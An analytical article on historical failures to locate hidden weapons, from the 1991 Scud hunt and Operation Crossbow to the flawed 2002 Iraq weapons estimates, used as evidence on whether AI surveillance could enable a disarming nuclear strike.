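# Historical failures to locate hidden weapons as evidence on the limits of AI surveillance

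## Why finding most hidden weapons is not enough

States that own nuclear, biological or chemical weapons usually hide at least some of them, and rival intelligence services spend much effort looking. Some of the best-known searches went badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft had great trouble finding Iraq's truck-borne Scud missiles. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after their agencies had reported weapons stockpiles that did not exist. A search can produce a miss (false negative), where the searcher fails to detect or recognise a real weapon or programme, or a false alarm (false positive), where the searcher reports something harmless or nonexistent as a weapon.

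In AI surveillance, machines do most of the searching, combining and interpreting of data from sensors, intercepts and records. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised the worry, though not as a forecast, that powerful AI might devise ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines. A nuclear arsenal might then no longer protect its owner from a state far ahead in AI. Whether this could happen depends largely on whether anyone could carry out a complete search, meaning one that finds every weapon and gives the searcher good reason to believe it has.

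### What a few missed weapons can do

A state's retaliatory capability consists of the weapons it could still use to do serious harm after an enemy has attacked it. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that survived a first attack. A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy all of an opponent's retaliatory weapons before the opponent can use them. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) stressed the difference between being able to strike first and being able to strike second. He argued that comparing the two sides' stocks of bombs is misleading, because only the weapons that can still strike back after an enemy's attack deter that attack.

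Nuclear weapons are unusually well suited to retaliation. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the political scientist Daryl Press explains that they are small enough to hide easily, each one does enormous damage, and defences cannot stop every missile that carries them. An attacker therefore has to find nearly all of them. Some sit in silos at known locations, but others are on submarines or on mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire missiles and can move between hiding places. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who write on AI and nuclear deterrence, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that an attacker would have to locate every one of these at the same moment. They said an attacker could also block retaliation by disabling the networks that carry the launch order, or by building missile defences good enough to stop whatever the victim fires.

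Press describes a disagreement among specialists over how many weapons must be able to survive an attack in order to deter it. Optimists hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, since few leaders would run a small risk of terrible retaliation. Pessimists want retaliation to be assured, because deterrence has to work in the middle of a war, against an enemy who may be enraged or desperate. Press notes that nearly all nuclear-armed governments have sided with the pessimists when planning their own forces.

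Wohlstetter was an early pessimist about small nuclear forces. A journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even if the bombers stood at ten separate places in extremely strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack on it. But this figure assumes that the enemy knows where the bombers are. Otherwise it would have nowhere to aim. His example therefore shows only that ten weapons are too few once the enemy has found them.

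Missing some biological weapons is dangerous for a different reason. Amodei points out that biological agents spread on their own, while defenders must very quickly organise detection, vaccination and treatment for large numbers of people. This applies to contagious diseases such as smallpox, but much less to anthrax, which rarely passes between people. A laboratory can regrow a stock of either from a surviving culture, so destroying nine-tenths of a biological arsenal may remove far less than nine-tenths of the danger.

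### The steps of a search

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles a country must clear to retaliate, from operating its weapons safely and affordably in peacetime to destroying the target. A country searching for hidden weapons also has hurdles to clear, and failing at any of them can leave the enemy with a usable weapon.

1. Learning that the weapon type exists. Nobody looks for a weapon they have not imagined. Cameras may be of little use at this point, and the first word may come from a human source, meaning a person with inside knowledge who reports to an intelligence service.
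2. Estimating how many there are. A searcher who has found 18 launchers needs to know whether the enemy built 18 or 25.
3. Locating each one, which may mean searching a continent's roads or an ocean.
4. Recognising it. Analysts and software know an object by its signature: observable traces such as shape, heat, radio signals or radar return. Decoys copy signatures and netting hides them. Many biological and nuclear facilities are also dual-use, serving both civilian and military purposes, so that seeing the building does not settle what it is for.
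5. Keeping track of it until the attack arrives. Here the revisit time matters, the interval between two looks at the same place by a sensor or group of sensors. In a ten-minute gap, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can move 10 kilometres.
6. Confirming its destruction. Damage assessment is the work of judging after an attack what the weapons hit and whether it still works.
7. Judging that none remain. No sensor detects absence. This judgement rests on the earlier count, and on confidence that no unknown type or hiding place exists.

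More sensors and faster analysis help most directly with locating, recognising and tracking weapons. They may help less with deciding what to look for or when it is safe to stop searching.

An attacker must first find hidden weapons and then destroy them, and the losses at each step compound. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American planners thought they knew of no more than about 60% of the Soviet missiles on the island, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. General Maxwell Taylor said the best he could offer was to destroy 90% of the known missiles. On those figures, a strike would have destroyed at most about 54% of all the missiles (0.6 × 0.9). The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* records that Taylor and the defence secretary,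 Robert McNamara, told Kennedy an air strike could not guarantee destroying them all.

### The arithmetic of finding everything

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that tracking one mobile launcher is much easier than tracking all of them in time to act. Suppose that a searcher finds each weapon with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of finding all *n* weapons is then *p*^*n*.

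| Number of weapons | Chance of finding all if *p* = 0.90 | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.999 | *p* needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% | 99% | 0.9949 |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% | 98% | 0.9974 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% | 95% | 0.9990 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 37% | 90% | 0.9995 |

A searcher with an independent 95% chance of finding each of 20 weapons has a 36% chance of finding them all, a 38% chance of missing exactly one, and a 26% chance of missing two or more. For a 95% chance of finding all of 100 weapons, *p*, the chance of finding each one, must be about 0.9995, or one miss in roughly 2,000. When misses are rare, the chance of finding all *n* weapons, *p*^*n*, is close to *e*^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number of misses, *n*(1 − *p*). A 95% chance of total success therefore requires *m* to be about 0.05, whatever the size of the arsenal.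 This means that a defender who doubles the arsenal halves the miss rate the attacker can tolerate.

The probability of destroying any one weapon, *p*, is the product of the success rates at each stage of the attack. If the attacker locates, recognises, tracks and destroys a weapon with 98% success at each stage, *p* is 0.98^4, or about 0.92. The chance of destroying all 20 weapons is then only about 20%.

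The same arithmetic applies to silos, but there the attacker can improve the odds. Press estimates that two American warheads had a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96% chance today. Even at 96%, the chance of destroying all of 100 silos is under 2%. But Press also argues that better accuracy lets an attacker aim three or more warheads at each silo. If warheads fail independently, a third raises the chance of destroying each silo to about 99.2%, and the chance of destroying all 100 to about 45%. Extra warheads don't help in this way against a launcher that nobody has found, unless the attacker bombards the whole area where it might be.

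It is usually wrong to assume that each launcher's chance of being found is independent of the others', because one hiding method can protect a whole fleet. Thomas MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that simple changes in how crews operate mobile missiles would make them easily survivable today, and such changes would presumably apply to every crew. Readiness also affects all launchers together. Govind Pimpale observes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime and would disperse them on alert. The same search might therefore find almost all of them one week and far fewer the next.

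This doesn't always favour the defender. If 20 launchers share one hiding method, and a searcher has a 95% chance of having worked out how to detect it, the average detection rate is still 95%. But the chance of finding all 20 is also 95%, compared with 36% if each launcher were detected independently. In the remaining 5% of cases, the searcher finds none.

Looking again helps less when misses share a cause. If each look has an even chance of spotting a launcher, ten independent looks leave about one chance in a thousand of missing it. But if the launcher sits in a tunnel that the searcher doesn't know about, ten thousand looks of the same kind will still miss it. AI surveillance can provide many more looks and interpret each one better, so it should help most with misses that come from chance. It would need a different kind of evidence to find weapons hidden in a way that defeats the sensor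 altogether.

Some attackers might accept missing a few weapons. If they could tolerate up to two survivors out of 20, a searcher with a 95% chance of finding each weapon would succeed 92% of the time. Winter-Levy describes a school of thought, long influential in American policy, that aims to limit damage and sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Its critics answer that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be devastating. Missile defence would also lower the standard, since it might stop some of the weapons the search missed. But by Winter-Levy's figure, a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so leaders who could tolerate only two surviving warheads would still have to find every submarine.

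The formula also leaves out the searcher's confidence. No state can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target. Lalwani adds that to be certain where every weapon is, a state would have to be certain it had seen through every countermeasure. Yet a government might act on a mistaken belief that it had found them all, or its rival might fear that it would. Geist and Lohn (2018) warned in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that a tracking system can be destabilising merely because states believe it is capable.

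### From past failures to AI surveillance

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* acknowledges that AI's effect on nuclear stability cannot yet be assessed empirically, because the use of AI in the nuclear domain is at too early a stage. Past searches offer indirect evidence. Capable intelligence services, using the best instruments of their day, missed real weapons and reported others that did not exist. They failed at steps that any future searcher must also take, so a state with AI surveillance would probably not find every weapon either.

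Past failures to find hidden weapons are weak evidence about AI surveillance if machines remove the obstacle that caused them. An agency that missed a launcher because it had too few aircraft, or too few people to study the photographs, tells us little about a state with thousands of sensors and software that can run continuously. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 brief by Keir Lieber and Press, contrasts the difficulty of the 1991 search with the radar satellites, drones and ground sensors that came later. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that expense, not physical impossibility, has prevented disarming strikes, and that a large AI lead could reduce that expense. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, describe a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing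 tenfold from 2030, which would produce a century of progress in the following decade. They stress how uncertain the technology is.

Hiders can use AI as well. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports RAND Corporation researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may improve deception and work as a "fog of war machine". At a workshop that Geist and Lohn describe, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on networks that generate realistic fakes, disagreed because it thought most learning systems were inherently open to manipulation. Optimists about AI search therefore need to show both that AI can remove an old obstacle to finding weapons and that hiders cannot easily replace it with a new one.

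The inference also fails if the famous cases are unrepresentative. They may be, since the United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine, according to the Belfer Center brief.

How much we can learn from a case depends heavily on whether there is evidence of what was really there that is independent of the search being judged. Postwar surveys are valuable because investigators can compare pilots' claims with wreckage, records and the other side's testimony. Official inquiries can show why analysts believed what they did, which a count of hits and misses cannot. Defectors and opened archives reveal programmes that outsiders misjudged for years, though too late to help the original searchers. North Korea's programme has not been independently established in this way, so it shows what searchers have to work with while the weapons are still hidden. Studying successful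 searches can show what made them succeed, and it avoids drawing every lesson from disasters.

Evidence about AI tools is more recent. In the 2026 war in Iran, AI targeting tools were used against a real opponent, but secrecy and wartime claims make the results hard to check. In tests of detection software, the testers know exactly what is in each image, but the opponent is often missing or simulated. Modelers can vary the number of satellites, the speed of the launchers or the quality of the decoys one at a time, but their results are only as good as their assumptions about what the hider will do.

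## Hunts for mobile missiles, checked after the war

Early on 18 January 1991, one day into the American-led air campaign to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, Iraq began firing Scud missiles at Israel. The Scud was a Soviet ballistic missile whose range Iraqi engineers had doubled, to about 600 kilometres, by adding fuel and shrinking the warhead. It was so inaccurate that coalition commanders thought it militarily insignificant. But Saddam Hussein hoped Israel would strike back and Arab states would then leave the coalition, and political pressure to stop the launches soon became intense. Aircraft hunted the launchers day and night for the rest of the war, but Iraq still fired 88 missiles.

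### How investigators checked the claims

The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) gives the fullest account of the hunt. The Air Force commissioned the multi-volume study six months after the war, and Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University directed it. His staff of civilians and officers built a database of more than 40,000 strikes, interviewed planners, aircrew and intelligence analysts, and compared wartime claims with what United Nations inspectors later found in Iraq. They had no Iraqi records, so they could rarely establish what had happened to a particular launcher. The survey's findings on mobile launchers are so unfavourable to air power that the Air Force's funding gives little reason to suspect bias in its favour.

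According to the survey's summary report, excerpted on FRONTLINE's *weapons* page, aircraft made roughly 1,500 strikes on targets connected with Iraq's missiles. Nearly half hit fixed launch sites or places where a launcher might hide, such as culverts and highway overpasses, and about 30% hit factories and other infrastructure. Only about 15%, or some 215 strikes, were reported attacks on mobile launchers. On roughly 1,000 further sorties, patrolling aircraft found no launcher and bombed something else.

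Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. Cohen's staff could not confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed even one. Before the war, American intelligence had put the number of Iraqi mobile launchers in the mid-thirties. The Pentagon judged this estimate too low in a 1992 report, but the U.S. Air Force survey described it as about right. If the estimate was about right, the coalition claimed to have destroyed nearly three times as many launchers as Iraq owned.

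After the war Iraq declared 19 mobile launchers to the inspectors, who destroyed ten and confirmed that Iraq had destroyed the other nine. If Iraq started with 35, that leaves 16 unaccounted for. The coalition may have destroyed some of these, Iraq may have kept a few hidden, as some inspectors suspected, and others may never have existed. Cohen's staff thought that the coalition might have destroyed a handful. The U.S. Air Force survey's volume on tactics adds that nobody can prove that the hunt destroyed none, either. The postwar evidence is good enough to refute a claim of 100 kills, but not to show whether the hunt destroyed none or a dozen.

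### Where the hunt went wrong

Some of the failures came before the war. Air planners assumed that Iraq would fire mainly from fixed sites, at least at first, and that mobile launcher crews would need several hours of detectable preparation. They gave little thought to decoys. Aircraft bombed the fixed launchers in western Iraq on the first night, and Iraq never used them. Most of the mobile launchers had probably left their bases by the end of August 1990. American analysts had noticed vehicles disappearing a few at a time but could not find where they had gone. The analysts' reports were heavily qualified, and planners did not realise from them that the whole force was dispersing. So the coalition went to war without knowing where the launchers were hidden or which launch points Iraqi teams had surveyed in advance.

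This was mainly a lack of prior knowledge, as with Iraq's nuclear programme, where the planners had never identified most of the sites. But planners also ignored some of what analysts did know. *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts* (Kipphut, 2003) describes how analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, advised in December 1990 that the missile crews had dispersed, that they would need no more than an hour to launch, and that the signs of preparation the air planners were relying on would not appear. The planners still expected one to three hours' warning.

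Iraq had tried to remove those signs. Al-Ayyubi, who commanded Iraq's missile corps, later published his memoirs in a Jordanian newspaper, and they are available in translation as the CIA's *Iraqi Commander Memoirs on Missiles (4)* (1998). In September 1990 he proposed firing at night, camouflaging the launchers and shortening the preparations. He gave crews 35 minutes to prepare the extended-range missile, banned radio during the operation, and told them to withdraw immediately after firing. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001) puts the Iraqi preparation time at under half an hour, whereas Soviet crews had typically taken up to 90 minutes. Al-Ayyubi also boasts that his enemies misplaced his positions by scores of kilometres, but he inferred this from inspectors' questions and the American commander's memoirs, so the claim deserves little weight. His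 orders are better evidence because they match what the coalition observed.

The first reliable warning was therefore the launch itself. American early-warning satellites detected all 88 launches, but this was already late for an aircraft overhead, and the coordinates gave an area rather than a point a pilot could bomb. Crews of orbiting strike aircraft saw 42 launches but located the target well enough to drop weapons in only eight cases. Over 80% of launches took place at night, when a pilot might see the flame from a great distance and nothing afterwards. The low success rate also casts some doubt on the 215 reported strikes on mobile launchers, since most were presumably on vehicles that no pilot had seen fire.

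Late warning explains only part of this, because the aircraft's sensors were also inadequate. Near the end of 1990, American F-111F, F-15E and F-16 crews flew against a real Scud launcher in a trial called Touted Gleem. Even with precise coordinates, the launcher was "virtually impossible to find", especially when its missile was lying flat. During the war, F-15E crews generally could not find a launcher even when told that it had just fired from somewhere within a single square mile. Patrols also flew at 12,000 to 15,000 feet or higher to stay above anti-aircraft guns. The Israelis complained at the time that this was too cautious. Lower patrols might have seen more, but would presumably have lost more aircraft.

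After firing, the crew drove for cover. The Pentagon calculated that a launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* (1992) reported that this could leave an aircraft 78 square miles to search. The search area is a circle with a five-mile radius, and it grows with the square of the delay. At the same speed, a two-minute response leaves about 3 square miles and a 50-minute response nearly 2,000. The real area was smaller because launchers kept close to major roads, and the coalition could have shrunk it further if it had known the hiding places. This part of the problem was mostly delay, so faster communications would have helped a lot.

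Pilots who found a suspicious vehicle still had to identify it. Fuel tankers gave off much the same heat and radar return as launchers. Iraq had also placed decoys in the launch areas, and UN observers said that, even on the ground, the best of them looked identical to the real thing from more than 25 yards away. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991) adds that Iraq tended to operate in areas full of other vehicles. The sensor was again the limit, because even a careful pilot could not see a difference that was missing from the infrared picture.

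Damage assessment was so poor that these mistakes went uncorrected. On 30 January the American command showed reporters a video of an F-15E attack and said that at least three and perhaps seven of the vehicles were mobile launchers. They were probably commercial fuel trucks. A-10 pilots alone claimed 51 launchers. Cohen's staff think a lull in launches during the third and fourth weeks gave commanders hope that some of the claims were true. Analysts did not fully understand Iraq's decoys until months after the war. The poor damage assessment was largely a failure of analysis, though nobody could inspect most of the wrecks on the ground, and the Defense Intelligence Agency noted that Iraq could quickly move or hide a damaged launcher.

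This last failure would be the most dangerous in a disarming strike. If the coalition had believed its own claims, it would have concluded that Iraq had no launchers left. It knew otherwise only because Iraq kept firing missiles. An attacker who made the same mistake about nuclear weapons would discover it when the other side retaliated.

### Special forces on the ground

Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, doubted that soldiers could search western Iraq, an area of about 29,000 square miles. But Israel was threatening to send its own forces, and the US government wanted to show that it was doing everything possible. British teams operated there from about 20 January and American teams from 7 February, moving at night and hiding by day.

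Teams on the ground could get much closer to the launchers than pilots could, and one British soldier recalled seeing the flame of a launch from 30 miles away. But the teams had trouble turning sightings into strikes. Fog, sandstorms and featureless desert slowed them down, and bombs arrived at least 50 minutes after a British team found a target. Some teams avoided the delay by attacking vehicles themselves with shoulder-fired missiles and explosives.

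Sources disagree on how many launchers the commandos claimed to have destroyed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* (1992) repeats an account in which commandos found nine launchers under one bridge. Senior American officers claimed as many as a dozen kills. The U.S. Air Force survey gives nine to eleven in its volume on effectiveness but "another score or so" in the summary report. UN inspectors later found substantial evidence against the high figures. By one count that Rosenau cites, Iraq still had 62 complete missiles, 12 Soviet-made launchers and seven Iraqi-built ones. A second count gives only ten launchers, and the larger figure seems to include some that were no longer complete. Neither count rules out a few kills, since nobody knows exactly how many launchers Iraq started with.

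### Suppressing launches without destroying launchers

In June 1992, after the kill claims had been discredited, Pentagon spokesman Pete Williams conceded that there was no accurate count of destroyed launchers and argued that the hunt should be judged by whether it had slowed Iraq's firing. This effect is called suppression, and it means that crews fire less often, or from worse places, because they fear attack. Unlike the destruction of a launcher, which is permanent, suppression may last only as long as the hunt continues.

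Iraq's launches fell from 4.7 a day in the first seven days (33 missiles) to 1.5 a day in the remaining 36 days (55 missiles). Whether the hunt caused the decline is disputed, and even the volumes of the survey differ in emphasis.

The U.S. Air Force survey's tactics volume makes the stronger case that the hunt suppressed launches. It compares 1991 with early 1988, when Iraq fired nearly 200 missiles at Iranian cities and Iran did not try to hunt the launchers. Iraq's weekly launch rate was 34% lower in 1991, even though it probably had about 30% more missiles. If launches rise in proportion to the stock, Iraq fired about half as many missiles as it could have (0.66 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.51).

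But the same volume also gives the best reason for doubt, which is that the launch rate followed a similar curve in 1988, when nobody was hunting the launchers. It started high, dropped, and then recovered. Crews in both wars may have used up the missiles stored near the front and then waited for more. In 1991, Iraq launched about as many missiles in the last eight days as in the second week, even though the hunters had had a month of practice. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the hunt had reduced the launch rate but warned that the comparison "cannot be viewed as conclusive", because Iraq had different aims in the two wars.

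The pattern of firing may be better evidence than the rate. Iraq fired 40 of the first 42 missiles in salvos but 27 of the last 39 singly, as one would expect if crews were finding it harder to move and coordinate. Iraq also never fired in full daylight, but al-Ayyubi had planned night firing four months before the war. That choice therefore came from the expectation of air attack, not from anything the patrols achieved, although the tactics volume takes it as a sign of respect for them.

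Rosenau compares launches from two regions to test whether the special forces contributed to this. The teams searched only the west, from which Iraq fired at Israel, and not the south, from which it fired at Saudi Arabia. He reports that the two launch rates were about the same after the first week, and concludes that the teams made little difference. The survey's figures don't fit this very well. Iraq aimed 27 of its first 50 missiles at Israel but only 15 of the remaining 38, so the western share fell. The fall might reflect the teams, the heavier air patrols in the west, or a decision by Iraq to fire at a Saudi military base instead, but with numbers this small it's hard to say.

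The hunt probably suppressed some launches, though the evidence doesn't support putting a percentage on it. This was valuable because smaller salvos were easier for missile defences to handle, and Rosenau credits the visible effort with helping to keep Israel out of the war. A disarming strike needs much more than suppression, because a launcher that spends a week hidden under a bridge can still be used to retaliate, and its crew may need only half an hour to fire once the aircraft leave.

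### Operation Crossbow

Air forces had faced much the same problem half a century earlier. From 1943 to 1945, the Allies ran Operation Crossbow, a campaign against Germany's pilotless V-1 flying bomb and its V-2 ballistic missile, an ancestor of the Scud. By Kipphut's figures, Allied aircraft dropped 136,789 tons of bombs and flew 68,913 strike sorties, about 28 times the 2,493 sorties usually given for the Scud hunt.

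The campaign worked much better before the launches began than afterwards. Between April 1943 and early June 1944 the Allies bombed research centres and the large launch and supply sites that Germany was building in France. The official American bombing survey concluded that attacks on the whole V-weapon system delayed its introduction by three to six months. German development problems also caused some of the delay. The survey could draw on captured German documents, which Cohen's staff lacked for Iraq. Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander, believed the invasion of Normandy might have been impossible if Germany had had the weapons six months earlier.

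After Germany began firing V-1s in June 1944, bombing did little to limit the launches. Germany averaged just over 80 a day that summer, while the Allies flew thousands of sorties against more than 250 targets. According to German sources, Allied aircraft never directly prevented a launch. The Germans had replaced their big sites with small, simple and well-camouflaged ones, but British leaders insisted on sending heavy bombers against the old sites even after intelligence had confirmed they were out of action. The launches stopped only when ground troops overran the launch areas.

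Kipphut's comparison suggests that an attacker does best by striking the fixed parts of a missile force, such as factories and construction sites, before the weapons are ready. This approach is of limited use against a state that has already built and dispersed its arsenal.

### What two failures can prove

The sensors were poor in both hunts, so these cases do not show that mobile missiles always escape. In 1944 Allied analysts depended heavily on photographs from aircraft that flew over and returned to base. In 1991 the coalition had satellites and infrared targeting pods, but the pods could not pick out a launcher even at known coordinates. It had only two aircraft with a new radar for tracking vehicles over a wide area. Both had been rushed from development testing, and they were also needed for other missions. William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief, argued in 1992 that the hunt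 might have gone far better with more of these aircraft.

Today's sensors and tracking software should greatly reduce delays in passing on a location, and probably prevent many of the confusions between launchers and fuel trucks. Even in 1991, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts had recognised by the end of the first week that Iraq was firing from a small number of fairly well-defined areas. These areas were still too large for aircraft to search effectively, but more sensors and faster software might have narrowed them further. The 2026 hunt for Iranian launchers is a fairer test of modern equipment than either of these campaigns.

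Poor sensors are a weaker explanation for failures caused by the hider's behaviour. Germany and Iraq both came to rely on small, concealed launchers, while their opponents kept bombing large fixed sites. *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002) found that hiding among civilian traffic, buildings and woods had also worked in Kosovo in 1999. A searcher has to notice each such change of method, and American planners in 1991 failed to do so even though their own analysts had warned them in writing.

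The coalition also had advantages in 1991 that an attacker planning a disarming strike would lack. It controlled the air over open desert for six weeks, and Iraq revealed a launch position 88 times by firing from it. Much of what the coalition learned about the launch areas came from those launches.

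## Official inquiries into the Iraq weapons estimates

American intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and overestimated them in 2002. In November 1990, analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the war they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. In 2002 the same agencies reported weapons that did not exist. The WMD Commission, a panel appointed by President George W. Bush, published its *Case Study* of Iraq in 2005. The *Case Study* traces the second error partly to the first, which had left analysts anxious not to miss another hidden programme.

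The biological programme stayed hidden for longer. Before the 1991 war, American analysts thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In early 1995 UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium in 1988 than its civilian laboratories could use. Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected that August. Iraq then admitted that it had made 30,165 litres, about 30 times the American estimate, and had armed bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. The weapons no longer existed by then, because Saddam had ordered Kamil in 1991 to destroy them without telling the inspectors.

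### What the agencies reported in 2002

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies pooled their views on Iraq in a National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and programs it described. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004), the group included over 1,200 British and American experts, who could go anywhere in occupied Iraq.

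| | What the agencies judged in October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007–2009 | Iraq ended the programme in 1991, and its ability to restart it then decayed |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile factories, and most of the programme was larger than before 1991 | Iraq destroyed its weapons soon after the 1991 war and had no mobile factories |
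| Chemical | Iraq probably had 100 to 500 tonnes of agent, much of it made in the past year | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that broke the UN's 150 km limit, and up to a few dozen hidden Scud-type missiles | Iraq did break the limit, but had kept no Scuds |

The agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence in the nuclear forecast. They also admitted that they lacked specific information on many important points. They attributed this gap to Iraq's skill at concealment and concluded that they were seeing only part of its weapons effort.

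The Iraq Survey Group's findings are about as reliable an account of Iraq's weapons as anyone is likely to get. Its investigators spent 15 months in the country, could enter any building, and questioned scientists and officials. Even with that access, it was hard to be sure that nothing was left. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation, the group's leader allowed a small possibility that some weapons remained.

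Three official inquiries used these findings, or earlier versions of them, to work out what had gone wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee published a 511-page report in July 2004, which drew on more than 200 witnesses and had the unanimous approval of nine Republicans and eight Democrats (Los Angeles Times, *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*). The committee found that the estimate's main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying intelligence (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). A British review under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported the same month. By then, according to the Acronym Institute, British intelligence had withdrawn important claims because their sources were unreliable, including a claim about recent production of biological agents. The WMD Commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles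 Robb, reported in March 2005. It had access to every document the agencies had used, and its account is detailed enough for readers to trace individual pieces of evidence from source to judgement.

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement depended mainly on high-strength aluminium alloy tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. American agencies learned of the attempt in March 2001 and obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA concluded that Iraq was building gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it very fast inside a tube called a rotor. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, disagreed because the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for rotors. It thought Iraq more probably wanted them for its 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

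The government already had the evidence that would have settled the matter. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it built those rockets from the same alloy, and the new tubes had the same dimensions as the old ones. The Department of Energy had circulated the measurements in August 2001. But the two main rocket analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official experts on conventional weapons, did not know them, and the center advised that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies. This advice made the CIA more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. One CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency turned down the request in September 2002 because it had already reached its conclusion.

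All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency treated this as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. But a tube that could be used in either centrifuges or rockets is evidence for centrifuges only if a centrifuge builder would be more likely than a rocket builder to order it. These tubes fitted the rockets exactly and would have needed substantial changes to work as centrifuge rotors.

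Analysts also fitted other details to the theory. They took the price, up to $17.50 per tube, as a sign that the purchase was unusually important, though an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for tubes with looser specifications. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the Army's analysts called this "a poorly disguised cover story", so either a confession or a denial would have supported the theory.

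The tight specifications were odd for a rocket, and the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had also accepted cruder tubes made in Iraq. It concluded that Iraqi engineers, under pressure from a demanding boss to make the rockets more accurate, had tightened the specifications without working out why the rockets were inaccurate. An analyst in Washington could hardly have guessed this, but the Department of Energy had pointed out that inexperienced engineers often over-specify parts when they copy a foreign design.

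### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Most of the evidence for mobile biological factories came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in vehicles to evade inspectors. That service shared what he said with the Americans but would not let them interview him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 of his reports. The Pentagon service did not try to establish whether he was honest, because it saw itself as only a "conduit" and thought that analysts were responsible for checking.

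Analysts could check whether Curveball's story was technically plausible, and it was. American contractors reproduced the design he described, and it worked. Satellite pictures confirmed that some of the buildings he mentioned existed. These checks showed that he knew something about fermentation and Baghdad, but not that his story was true.

In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service told the CIA that parts of Curveball's behaviour were typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that the trailers he described were supposed to have used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to fool the satellites.

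The October 2002 estimate cited multiple sources for the mobile factories, but besides Curveball there were only three, and each had provided a single report. One of the three recanted in 2003. The Pentagon's human intelligence service had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts began using it again two months later. The report went into the estimate and then into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

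Repeated reports from one source can mislead people badly. Suppose each of Curveball's reports should raise the odds that Iraq had mobile weapons factories by only 10%. A hundred such reports from independent sources would multiply the odds by nearly 14,000 (1.1^100). If they all come from one man who may have made up the whole story, the hundredth adds almost nothing to the first. The WMD Commission noticed a similar effect in the president's daily briefing, where a steady run of articles based on one source could look like confirmation.

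In December 2002 a CIA operations manager argued heatedly that nobody had vetted Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. The CIA's biological weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate, and her view prevailed. The doubts became milder as they passed up the hierarchy, especially in writing, and never reached Powell.

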